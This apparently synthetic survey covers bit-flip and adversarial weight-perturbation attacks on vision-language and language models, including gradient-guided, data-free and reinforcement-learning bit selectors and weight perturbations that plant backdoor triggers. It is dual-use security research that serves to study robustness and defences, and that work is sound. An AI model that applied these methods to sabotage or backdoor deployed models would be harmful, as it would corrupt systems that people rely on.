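# Robustness of contrastive and captioning vision-language models to adversarial weight perturbation

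## The models, their weights and what counts as a perturbation

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with images and text together. Some of these models match pictures with sentences, which makes them useful for search. Others write a caption for a picture or answer a question about it. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A weight perturbation is any change to those numbers after training, with the images and texts left untouched. A hardware fault can cause one by accident. A perturbation is adversarial when an attacker chooses it to do the most harm.

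Researchers have tested such changes directly on models that write captions and answer questions. There is much less published evidence for image search, so conclusions about it depend more on understanding how the models compute their scores.

### Contrastive models

A contrastive model has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

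The image encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and the text encoder, a transformer, does the same for a sentence. A learned matrix then maps each list into a shared space, and the model divides each resulting vector by its length. If u_i is the vector of image i and v_j is the vector of text j, the score of the pair is their dot product, c_ij = u_i · v_j. Since both vectors have length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1.

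Training works on batches of N matching pairs. Every image in the batch meets every text, which gives N² scores, of which N belong to true pairs. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}-\log\frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{c_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is large when image i scores higher with other texts than with its own, and the right-hand term is large when text i scores higher with other images than with its own. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues initialised τ at 0.07 and learned it during training, capping the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable without the cap.

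Dividing a vector by its length removes any change that only stretches or shrinks it, so a fault has an effect only if it changes the vector's direction. The temperature shapes training, but it divides every cosine by the same positive number, so a fault in the stored temperature would not reorder search results unless it caused numerical overflow.

SigLIP, another contrastive model, keeps the two encoders and replaces this loss with a separate yes-or-no judgement for each pair.

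### Captioning models and language backbones

Unlike a captioning model, CLIP cannot generate text. BLIP, from Salesforce Research, can both caption images and match them with text. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network with three modes. The first encodes the image and text separately and compares their vectors, much as CLIP does. The second, matching mode, processes the text together with the image and outputs a probability that they belong together. The third, decoding mode, writes a caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

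Image information reaches the words through cross-attention. Each block of the text network has a self-attention layer, in which text positions exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each position on its own. BLIP inserts a cross-attention layer between them. In this layer, each text position produces a query vector, compares it with a key vector from each image patch, and takes in an average over the patches, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In the decoder's self-attention, a position may draw only on earlier positions, since the later words do not exist yet. The decoder is trained with the usual language-model loss, the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens, image) over the caption.

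The matching encoder and the decoder share all their weights except those in self-attention. This reduced the pretrained model from 361 million parameters to 252 million, with slightly better scores on most of the tests. It also means that a corrupted weight in a shared layer is used in both matching and captioning. This applies only to the pretrained model, because Li and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies for retrieval and captioning, and a flipped bit in one copy does not affect the other.

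*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that this design couples vision and language weights so tightly that switching to a new language model usually takes substantial retraining. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by freezing a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model and training only a small transformer between them, the Q-Former. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, which collect information from the image through cross-attention. A linear layer then projects the 32 outputs to the width of the language model's word vectors, and the language model receives them before the text, as if they were 32 extra words.

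In BLIP-2, the cross-attention to the image is in the Q-Former, and the language model needs no new layers. The version built on Meta's OPT-2.7B language model has 3.8 billion parameters, and BLIP-2's pretraining changed 107 million of them, under 3%. Most of the rest is available to anyone who downloads OPT and the image encoder. BLIP-2 also scores image-text pairs without the language model, by comparing the text vector with each of the 32 query outputs and keeping the highest similarity. Damage confined to the language model can therefore ruin the captions without changing these matching scores.

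The language backbone of a vision-language model is the language model inside it that produces its text. LLaVA, a widely used assistant that answers questions about images, joins its image encoder to its backbone even more simply than BLIP-2 does. As Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Double Visual Defense*, LLaVA converts the outputs of a CLIP image encoder into vectors in the backbone's word space, and the backbone handles image and text tokens alike. Developers often reuse the same few backbones. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found three vision-language models built on each of three public language models: Prismatic models on Llama-2-7B, PaliGemma models on Gemma-2-2B, and two Idefics2 versions plus BakLLaVA on Mistral-7B.

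### Retrieval scores, caption scores and datasets

Image-to-text retrieval ranks a collection of texts against a query image, and text-to-image retrieval does the reverse. The standard measure is Recall@K, the share of queries with a correct match among the first K results, where K is usually 1, 5 or 10.

A contrastive model ranks candidates by cosine similarity only. BLIP uses cosine similarity to shortlist candidates, 256 on COCO and 128 on Flickr30K, and then reranks the shortlist by match probability. Reranking cannot recover a correct answer that missed the shortlist.

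Li and colleagues report in the BLIP paper that unperturbed CLIP reaches a Recall@1 of 88.0% for image-to-text and 68.7% for text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30K. Their largest BLIP model reaches 96.7% and 86.7%. The comparison somewhat favours BLIP, because that model was fine-tuned on COCO before being tested on Flickr30K. Both models exceed 99% Recall@10 for image-to-text retrieval, so a mild perturbation would barely change that score even if it changed many of the top-ranked results.

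Caption scores compare the model's sentence with sentences that people wrote for the same image. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang et al., 2015) describes the evaluation server that made several of these scores standard, including BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr. BLEU counts how many of the caption's word sequences also occur in a human caption. The common version, BLEU@4, takes the geometric mean of the precision for sequences of one to four words and applies a penalty if the caption is too short. METEOR also measures how much of the human caption the model covered, and it gives credit for word stems, synonyms and paraphrases, as *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) explains. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced the score of the same name as a measure of consensus with the human captions. It weights each word sequence by how rare it is across the dataset, so that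 matching "fire hydrant" adds a lot to the score and matching "a picture of" adds almost nothing, and computes the cosine between the weighted counts. CIDEr scores can exceed 100, and BLIP's largest model scores 136.7 on COCO.

None of these scores was designed to detect sabotage, and a fluent caption that names the wrong animal can still score well on BLEU@4. Suppose the human caption is "a man riding a horse" and a damaged model writes "a man riding a cow". Four of five words match, as do three of four word pairs, two of three triples and one of two quadruples. BLEU@4 against that one sentence is the fourth root of 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67 on the usual scale of 100. The undamaged BLIP model scores 40.4 over the COCO test set, although scores for a single sentence and a whole test set are not strictly comparable. CIDEr handles this error better because it gives rare words more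 weight, and the rare word here is the animal.

For question answering in the single-bit study, Wang and colleagues measure the relative accuracy drop, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the bit flip to accuracy before it. A model that falls from 60% to 30% has a relative accuracy drop of 0.5.

The datasets that recur are Flickr8k, Flickr30K and COCO. Flickr8k has about 8,000 photographs, each with five captions. Its larger successor, Flickr30K, has 31,783 images according to *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026), and retrieval tests normally use 1,000 of them. COCO has 328,000 images of everyday scenes. Its widely used captioning release has 82,783 training and 40,504 validation images with five captions each, and retrieval tests normally use 5,000 images. BLIP and BLIP-2 were trained partly on COCO, while neither paper lists Flickr8k or Flickr30K among its pretraining sets. COCO images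 therefore resemble the captioners' training data more closely than images from the other two datasets do.

### How a computer stores a weight

Large models usually keep their weights in a 16-bit floating-point format. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold an exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the digits. Of the 16-bit formats, FP16 has five exponent bits and ten digit bits, while BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven digit bits. Li and colleagues converted BLIP-2's frozen parts to FP16, or to BF16 for one family of language models, and found no loss of performance compared with 32-bit storage.

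The effect of a bit flip, which changes one stored binary digit, depends heavily on the digit's position. For a weight of 0.05 in BF16, flipping the last mantissa bit changes the value by less than 1%, and flipping the sign bit gives −0.05. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁷, which is far larger than almost anything the network adds to it.

INT8 quantization stores each weight as an 8-bit integer and saves half the memory. All weights in a group, typically one matrix or one row of it, share a scale factor s:

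$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{127},\qquad q=\mathrm{round}(w/s),\qquad w\approx s\cdot q$$

The computer stores each weight as an 8-bit integer q from −127 to 127 and multiplies q by a scale s to get the weight. In two's complement, the lower seven bits of q have values 1, 2, 4, …, 64, and the top bit has value −128. Flipping bit k, for k from 0 to 6, therefore changes q by 2^k, up or down, and the weight by s × 2^k.

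Suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 0.635, so that s = 0.005. A weight of 0.05 has q = 10, in binary 00001010. This is what single flips do to it:

| Bit flipped | New integer | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.050 |
| lowest (counts 1) | 11 | 0.055 |
| fourth (counts 8) | 2 | 0.010 |
| seventh (counts 64) | 74 | 0.370 |
| top (counts −128) | −118 | −0.590 |

Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight moves the integer by 128 steps, slightly more than the largest weight in the matrix, whereas in floating point it would only reverse the sign. No single flip can change the integer by more than this, so nothing near 10³⁷ can result as long as the scale stays intact. This is consistent with *How a Bit Becomes a Story* (Haider, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which flips bits in BLIP and BLIP-2 to alter their captions and describes quantized models as more robust than full-precision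 ones.

One unusually large weight raises the shared scale s for its whole group, so any bit flip in that group changes its weight by more. The same flip can also change a weight by different amounts in two related models, because each model has its own scales. Wang and colleagues stress this in the single-bit study, where they apply identical flips to a language model and to the vision-language models built on it.

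Quantization is itself a small weight perturbation, since rounding moves each weight by up to half a quantization step. To exclude this effect, Wang and colleagues compare the model with a flipped bit to an unflipped one that was rounded the same way. They quantize the attacked matrix, flip one bit and convert the matrix back, and the model then computes in BF16. Their results therefore describe an INT8 fault in a model that otherwise runs in floating point.

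### Random faults, bounded changes and chosen flips

Random faults are bit flips chosen without regard to what each weight does. The experimenter flips randomly chosen bits, or flips each bit with a small probability, and averages the results over many trials. This is the natural model for accidents and the baseline that any attack should beat.

With norm-bounded changes, the attacker may change every weight, but each only slightly. Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, allow no weight to change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change. They wanted to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. On a small text classifier for movie reviews, the trigger worked 92% of the time with ε = 0.01, while accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell from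 80.0% to 75.8%. The largest change was about 0.3% of the largest weight.

Chosen bit flips are the reverse case, because they change very few weights but can change each one a lot. A bit budget limits how many bits the attack may flip. Haider and colleagues set it at 20 bits per attack, with at most two in any one weight. If BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B were stored entirely in INT8, it would take up about 30 billion bits, so 20 flips would change fewer than one bit in a billion. There are too many combinations to try them all, so attackers rely on a bit selector, a method that ranks bits by the expected damage from flipping them.

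Results do not carry over easily between these settings. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by just over 100% of the largest weight in its group, compared with 0.3% in the backdoor experiment. A model can tolerate small shifts in all its weights and still fail when a single weight changes by a large amount. The average effect of random flips is also a poor guide to the effect of the worst one.

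All three differ from the better-known attacks on inputs, which leave every weight unchanged. Parekh, for instance, altered 7 of the 577 patches of an image to make BLIP write captions of his choosing, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) measured how small rewordings of a query reorder CLIP's image rankings.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Most studies assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and every weight and can compute gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight. Haider and colleagues assume the same knowledge and also let the attacker flip specific bits within the budget. They rule out poisoned training data, altered inputs and retraining.

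For models that people can download, the knowledge half of this assumption is easy to meet. Wang and colleagues weaken it further in the single-bit study. Their attacker knows the public language model completely, but knows only which backbone the target vision-language model uses and how its parameters are laid out. The attacker has no access to the target's weights, gradients or answers. The attacker may flip exactly one bit and aims only to lower accuracy, whatever the wrong answers are.

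The ability to change weights is the harder of the two requirements to meet. Haider and colleagues list the known physical causes: radiation that disrupts memory cells, activity in some memory cells that corrupts their neighbours, malicious circuitry hidden in a chip, and irregularities in the supply voltage or clock signal. Garg and colleagues consider an attacker who needs no hardware fault and instead publishes a slightly altered copy of a popular model or breaks into the server that hosts it.

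Neither of the two bit-flip studies caused a physical fault. Haider and colleagues emulate one by flipping the bits in software. Wang and colleagues declare the physical side out of scope. They specify each bit by its place in the model and make no claim about where it would sit in a memory chip. This approach is normal in the field and makes experiments easy to repeat, but it leaves open how often a real attacker could hit the intended bit.

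Haider and colleagues answer that their results give an upper bound on the damage from real faults. That seems partly right, since a real attacker would have less control. But their search is a heuristic, so the 20 bits it finds may not be the worst 20. Against an attacker with equal control and a better search, the figures are a lower bound.

### Two meanings of "adversarial weight perturbation"

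The phrase names an attack and also a training method, and both uses date from 2020. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced the training method, often shortened to AWP. It trains the weights w to do well even under the worst small change v:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(w+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{ for each layer } l$$

Here ρ is the average loss on adversarially altered inputs, and γ limits the size of the change relative to the layer's own weights. At each step the algorithm adds v, computes the update at the shifted weights and then subtracts v, so the finished model contains no perturbation. The method, for which "AWP training" is a safer name, was designed to make image classifiers more robust to altered images, not to protect against corrupted memory. Whether it also provides that protection is an empirical question.

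A few months later, Garg and colleagues used the phrase for a change that an attacker makes to a finished model and leaves in place. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) notes both uses, then limits the term to perturbations that plant a backdoor. This is narrower than the plain sense of a harmful change to the weights. Haider and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ran the experiments closest to that plain sense, but they use the terms "fault injection" and "bit-flip attacks".

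## How damaging weights are found

A bit is a good target for an attacker if flipping it changes its weight by a large amount and the model's output depends heavily on that weight. The number format determines how much the weight changes. Finding out how much the output depends on the weight takes more work, and published methods differ in how they do it.

### How far one flip moves a weight

Take an INT8 weight with s = 0.01 and q = 5. The weight is 0.05 and its stored bits are 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4 and changes the weight by −0.01. Flipping the sign bit turns 5 into −123 and changes the weight by −1.28, about 26 times its original size. With the direction of the change written in, the INT8 rule for a stored digit b_k at position k is

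$$\Delta w = s\,v_k\,(1-2b_k),\qquad v_k=2^k \text{ for } k=0,\dots,6,\qquad v_7=-128$$

The factor in brackets is +1 when a 0 becomes a 1 and −1 when a 1 becomes a 0, so the stored bit determines the direction of the change. The sizes of the eight possible flips add up to 255 steps, and the sign bit accounts for 128 of them, so some bit selectors search only the sign bits.

In floating-point weights, the damage from a bit flip depends even more on which bit is flipped. In *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) flipped bits in Stable Diffusion 2.0, an older text-to-image model that uses CLIP's text encoder and stores its weights in FP16. Every weight in the transformer layers they examined was smaller than 1 in magnitude, so its first exponent bit was 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.05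 becomes about 3,277. The second exponent bit was 1 in 68.7% of the weights, and flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 256. This is much like deleting the weight, which a large network usually tolerates.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by generating an image with the faulty model and computing its CLIP score, which is 100 times the cosine between the image and prompt vectors, with negative values set to zero. Only flips of the first exponent bit clearly lowered this measure of image-text agreement. The evidence for the other bits is limited because the bit-by-bit test used one weight matrix and one prompt (a BMW car), with 50 repeats per bit.

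The larger experiments flipped only the first exponent bit, and the damage depended heavily on where the flip occurred. The undamaged model averaged 30.22 over five prompts. One flip in an attention layer's value matrix, which produces the content that the layer passes on, lowered the average by 5 to 13 points in the blocks that shrink the image representation. In the middle block, the average never fell below 28.8. All the faults were in the image generator, so these scores measure damage to its images, not how well CLIP itself withstands a flip.

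### Estimating damage from the gradient

ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 93 million bits in INT8, which gives more than 4 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of bits to flip. That is too many to test one by one, so an attacker needs a way to estimate the effect of flipping every bit at once, and can use the gradient to do this.

Let L(w) be the loss on a batch of examples and let Δ be a change to the weights. A Taylor expansion gives

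$$L(w+\Delta)=L(w)+\sum_i g_i\Delta_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j+\dots$$

Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and H_ij measures how fast that slope changes as weight j moves. If only one weight changes, and only slightly, everything after the first sum is negligible. The estimated damage is then the gradient times the weight change:

$$\Delta L\approx g_i\,\Delta w_i = g_i\,s\,v_k\,(1-2b_k)$$

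A single backward pass, which training uses to compute gradients, yields every g_i. The attacker can then score every bit in the model with simple multiplication. BLADE, the selector Haider and colleagues built for captioning models, also starts from gradients.

Suppose the weight from the INT8 example has g = −0.3, so that lowering it raises the loss. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by −1.28, which raises the estimated loss by −0.3 × −1.28 = 0.384. Flipping the lowest bit raises it by only 0.003. If the gradient were +0.3, flipping the sign bit would lower the estimated loss. The most damaging choice would then be the seventh bit, which turns 5 into 69 and raises the estimated loss by 0.192.

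The first-order estimate fails when the change in a weight is large. Training pushes gradients towards zero, so a weight the model depends on can have almost no slope at its trained value. If g = 0 and the curvature is H, the first-order estimate is zero for every bit, but flipping the sign bit changes the weight by 1.28, which gives a second-order term of ½ × H × 1.28², or about 0.82H. Even the second-order term can't predict the effect of an exponent flip that multiplies a weight by 65,536. The estimate can also be too high, because once an attention layer puts all its attention on one position, pushing it further in that direction changes nothing.

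It also fails when flips interact, because adding up first-order estimates leaves out the terms H_ij Δ_i Δ_j. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give a clear example from convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. A kernel's response to an image patch x is the sum of w_i x_i. Reversing the signs of two weights changes it by

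$$\Delta y=-2(w_i x_i+w_j x_j)$$

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and an edge-detecting kernel has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Flipping the signs of two weights in the same kernel therefore often changes the output in opposite directions, and the changes partly cancel. Galil and colleagues found that two sign flips in MobileNetV3-Large removed 81% of the accuracy. Adding a third flip in the same kernel reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while adding it in a different kernel increased the loss to 94%.

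Flips can also reinforce one another. In *FlipLLM*, Khalil and Hoque (2025) flipped a chosen set of bits one by one in three text-only language models. Accuracy stayed fairly steady after one or two flips but fell to almost zero after four or five. A method that scores each bit alone could easily miss such a set.

### Combining gradients with trial flips

Progressive bit search addresses part of this problem by testing the bit flips selected using the gradient. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed it for quantized image classifiers in *Bit-Flip Attack*, after finding that floating-point classifiers were too easy to attack. Flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break a full-precision ResNet-18.

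The search first computes the gradient for each stored bit, which by the chain rule is g_i s v_k. In each layer it takes the bit with the largest gradient, flips it if the flip should raise the loss, measures the real loss and then undoes the flip. After visiting every layer, it keeps only the flip that produced the highest measured loss. It then recomputes the gradients on the damaged model and repeats until accuracy has collapsed.

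The search uses the gradient only to pick candidate bits, then chooses between layers by measuring the loss. Recomputing the gradient also accounts for the flips already made. This kind of search tends to miss pairs of bits that are harmless to flip separately but do severe damage together. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes a fallback in which the search tries combinations of two or more bits when no single flip helps the attack.

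The attacker needs all the weights and a small batch of images, 256 in the ImageNet experiments. The attacker does not need labels, because the undamaged model's outputs serve as the targets. Each flip requires a backward pass plus one trial evaluation per layer.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, 13 bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 flips, and AlexNet needed 17. These counts are medians of five trials. By comparison, 100 random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number of flips needed depends on the batch of images more than these medians suggest. On CIFAR-10, a smaller test with ten classes, breaking one 8-bit network took between 8 and 31 flips across five trials.

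The location of the flipped bits also mattered here. Rakin and colleagues restricted the attack to one layer of VGG16, another classifier. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. They attribute this to noise introduced early growing as later layers process it, but caution that this may not hold for other architectures. In the ResNets, whose skip connections carry information around layers, the chosen bits were spread more evenly.

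### Searching language models

Progressive bit search works poorly on large language models. *AttentionBreaker* (2024), a framework for text-only models, attributes this to the repeated gradient calculations, which become too slow and exhaust memory as models grow. Khalil and Hoque also cite experiments in which the 2019 attack often failed to degrade language models even after hundreds of iterations.

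AttentionBreaker first scores each weight by combining its size with its gradient. It uses the scores to find sensitive layers and pick candidate weights within them, then passes the candidates to an evolutionary search called GenBFA. Such a search keeps a population of possible sets of bits to flip, creates variants by altering and combining them, and retains those that do the most damage with the fewest flips. Because it measures the effect of whole sets, it can find flips that work only in combination, but every generation requires a large number of model evaluations.

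An attacker using GenBFA needs the weights, gradients and some test questions. As few as three bit flips were enough to cripple a language model with billions of parameters. However, *SilentStriker* (2025), which proposes an attack that keeps the text fluent, reports that GenBFA makes models write gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rises sharply, so a simple check on the output would catch GenBFA.

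*SBFA* (2025) reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. It ranks bits by an ImpactScore and skips some candidates to speed up the search. A single flip brought several text-only models close to zero accuracy, and *TFL* (2026) lists the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families among them. Wang and colleagues flip selected bits one at a time to examine how much each bit in a larger set contributes.

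### Choosing bits without data

All the methods so far run the model on examples. Galil and colleagues avoid this with Deep Neural Lesion, or DNL, which rests on the curvature term that the first-order estimate drops. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight turns w into −w, a change of −2w. If the gradient is near zero and interactions between weights are ignored, the expected damage is

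$$\Delta L_i\approx\tfrac12 H_{ii}(-2w_i)^2=2H_{ii}w_i^2$$

If the loss has similar curvature with respect to every weight in a layer, flipping the signs of the weights largest in magnitude does the most damage. DNL sorts the weights in the first ten layers of a classifier by magnitude and flips the signs of the top few, taking at most one per convolutional kernel. The attacker must be able to read and change the weights but does not need to run the model. Finding the weights to flip takes roughly as much computation as reading through all of them once.

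A variant called 1P-DNL adds one forward and one backward pass on a random input, such as an image of pure noise. It ranks weights by

$$S_i=|w_i|+\left|w_i g_i+\tfrac12 w_i^2 g_i^2\right|$$

where g_i is now the gradient of the model's summed outputs and g_i² stands in for the curvature. This is useful for ranking but is not a prediction of the damage. For a sign flip, the Taylor terms would be −2w_i g_i + 2w_i² H_ii, with different coefficients and the opposite sign on the gradient.

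Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers and report that ten sign flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of them. ConvNeXt-Base and ResNet-152 were more robust, losing 28% and 32% of their accuracy to ten flips chosen by plain DNL. Even 100,000 random sign flips had no consistent effect on many of the classifiers.

The result most relevant to vision-language models is for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the general kind that CLIP and BLIP use as image encoders. Four bit flips chosen by 1P-DNL removed 99.1% of its accuracy, and five chosen by DNL removed 99.3%. Progressive bit search needed ten flips to remove 90.9%. This ViT was a classifier, though, so its accuracy can't be used to work out how much such flips would change the direction of a CLIP embedding.

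Object detectors are a little closer to vision-language models, because a detector passes features from a shared image network (its backbone) to separate output modules, somewhat as LLaVA passes image features to a language model. One sign flip in the backbone of Mask R-CNN cut its average precision for bounding boxes, a standard detection score, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one example the damaged detector still traced the outline of a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label, which suggests that corrupted features can preserve an object's location while losing its identity.

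The experiments with text encoders are harder to interpret. Galil and colleagues attacked BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models trained to classify text, and report average accuracy reductions of 70% to 83% over the first ten flip budgets. All three tasks have two possible answers, so a model reduced to guessing would still be right about half the time, a reduction of roughly 45%. The reported figures imply accuracies of about 15% to 27%, so either the damaged models were systematically wrong or the scoring counted something other than a wrong choice between two answers. These figures need an independent check before anyone applies them to CLIP's text encoder.

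The same methods work on models that generate text. Two DNL flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to zero, and its answers became repeated stock phrases. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a small share of its internal subnetworks, and the two flips were in different subnetworks. Galil and colleagues suggest that attention spreads the corruption to tokens that never passed through the damaged subnetworks.

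The rule of attacking early layers has exceptions. It holds for ShuffleNetV2, an image classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers. Five flips chosen from the whole network removed 0.39% of its accuracy, while one flip chosen from the first ten layers removed 93.9%. But in Qwen3-4B, 30 DNL flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 chosen from all layers removed all of it. No vision-language model was tested, so there is no direct evidence about which layers DNL should target in BLIP or LLaVA.

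It is just as uncertain which bit does the most damage when flipped. Galil and colleagues compared sign and exponent flips in 11 vision classifiers. After ten flips, sign flips did more damage in six and exponent flips in five, although they describe sign flips as usually stronger in vision models. Exponent flips were clearly more damaging in the three language models, where one well-chosen exponent flip in the first five blocks reduced each model's score to zero.

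The argument for DNL also depends on the number format, because one bit flip cannot negate most INT8 weights. For example, turning 5 into −5 would take seven flips. Galil and colleagues describe the classifiers as INT8 in their main comparison with other attacks, but present largely the same results as full precision in an appendix. Until this discrepancy is resolved, DNL is best treated as an attack on floating-point weights.

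### Flipping a shared scale factor

In an INT8 model, an attacker can leave the integers alone and change the scale that they share. If s goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the weight with q = 5 doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and every other weight in the group doubles with it. Since w_i = s q_i, the first-order estimate for a change in the scale is

$$\Delta L\approx\Delta s\sum_i q_i g_i$$

Flipping one bit in a scale changes a whole group of weights at once, although some of the effects may cancel out. There are also far fewer scales than weights, so the attacker has a much smaller set of bits to search.

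*Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Flip-S, an attack on the scale factors of a quantized model. The attacker wants the model to misclassify images that contain a prepared trigger, which is a narrower goal than general damage. The search therefore needs the trigger as well as access to the quantized model. It selects critical bits in the scale factors that are at least 4 KB apart in memory. Earlier attacks on vision transformers had chosen bits too close together to be flipped realistically by known memory faults.

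The tests of Flip-S covered five vision transformers, all image classifiers, at two levels of quantization, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 50 flips, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on every model, while earlier methods typically stayed below 80%. Flip-S needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best previous attack to reach an equal or higher success rate.

### Searching a vision-language model

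FlipLLM is the selector in this group with results on a vision-language model. Khalil and Hoque tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a version with 7 billion parameters and 8-bit weights, alongside three text-only models. It flips only the top bit of each chosen weight and begins, like AttentionBreaker, with a score for every weight in layer l:

$$S^l=\alpha\,|\nabla W^l_N|+(1-\alpha)\,|W^l_N|$$

FlipLLM scores each weight by combining its gradient and its value, each rescaled so that layers are comparable. With α = 0.5, the two count equally. In each layer, FlipLLM flips the most significant bits of the highest-scoring 0.1% of weights, measures the accuracy and restores the weights. It then considers only the layer where accuracy fell furthest.

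The second stage is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The state is the current set of flips, and the actions are adding a weight, removing one or swapping one for another. After each action, the program measures accuracy again and updates its estimates. This requires gradients and questions with known answers, 1,000 of them for each of LLaVA's two tests.

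On VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs, seven flips took LLaVA's score from 78.2% to 0.5%. On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing that appears in the image, the score fell from 62.5% to 0.3%. Khalil and Hoque also ran three alternatives on VQAv2:

| How the bits were chosen | Flips | VQAv2 score afterwards | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipLLM | 7 | 0.5% | 22 hours |
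| GenBFA | 7 | 0.6% | 48 hours |
| Gradient-based search | 1,150 | 75.1% | not compared |
| At random, in FlipLLM's chosen layer | 10,000 | 77.8% | none |

FlipLLM and GenBFA did nearly identical damage with the same number of flips, so FlipLLM's advantage on LLaVA is speed. The difference from the other two rows is much larger. LLaVA lost only 0.4 points to 10,000 random flips in the same layer where seven chosen flips destroyed its performance.

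Despite the result in the third row, gradients seem to work well for drawing up a shortlist, as long as the attacker then tests combinations from it. Khalil and Hoque repeated their own search on Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, with α = 1, so the initial score used only gradients. The search needed only 6.4 flips on average, compared with 5.0 for the mixed score and 7.1 for weight size alone.

A second set of trials on Llama supports this. Random search left accuracy at 12.3% after 47 flips. A greedy method that always took the best immediate step lowered it to 2.8% with 15 flips, and Q-learning took 18 hours and lowered it to 0.21% with five. When Q-learning started from randomly chosen weights in the same layer, it needed an estimated 500 flips after the usual number of steps, so most of the benefit may come from the shortlist of starting weights.

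Accuracy drops by similar amounts in text-only models. Five bit flips took Llama 3.1 8B from 69.9% to 0.21% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Six took DeepSeek-V2 from 71.3% to 0.19%, and five took GPT-2 Large from 30.5% to 0.35%. Khalil and Hoque describe the Llama result as close to chance, but guessing would score 25% because each MMLU question has four options. A score near zero suggests the models had stopped giving valid answers, which would fit the gibberish seen with GenBFA.

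There are reasons to want a replication. The published reward is

$$r=-\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{\text{number of flips}}$$

Q-learning maximizes reward, but this formula gives small, destructive sets the lowest reward. Presumably the program uses the opposite sign. The published algorithm also starts with the full shortlist, which is 8,000 weights for Llama, and makes 50 changes. If each change adds, removes or swaps one weight, as described, the algorithm could not reduce the set to five. The description alone is not enough to reproduce the reported results, though they may well be correct. Khalil and Hoque planned to release the code only once the paper was accepted.

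Findings also conflict on where the dangerous bits are. FlipLLM found them mainly in attention projections, the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs, and in normalization layers, which keep signals at a steady scale. It rarely selected the feed-forward layers. SBFA found critical bits across many layers and parameter types. FlipLLM searches only one layer, chosen for its sensitivity, so it may miss many equally harmful bits in other layers. The LLaVA scores also do not separate damage to the image encoder from damage to the language backbone, which matters when deciding which part to protect.

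The compute needed for the search rises quickly with model size. Khalil and Hoque project 8,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion parameters. Scaling Llama's 18 hours in proportion to model size would give fewer than 200, so they evidently expect compute to grow faster than size, although they describe the scaling as linear.

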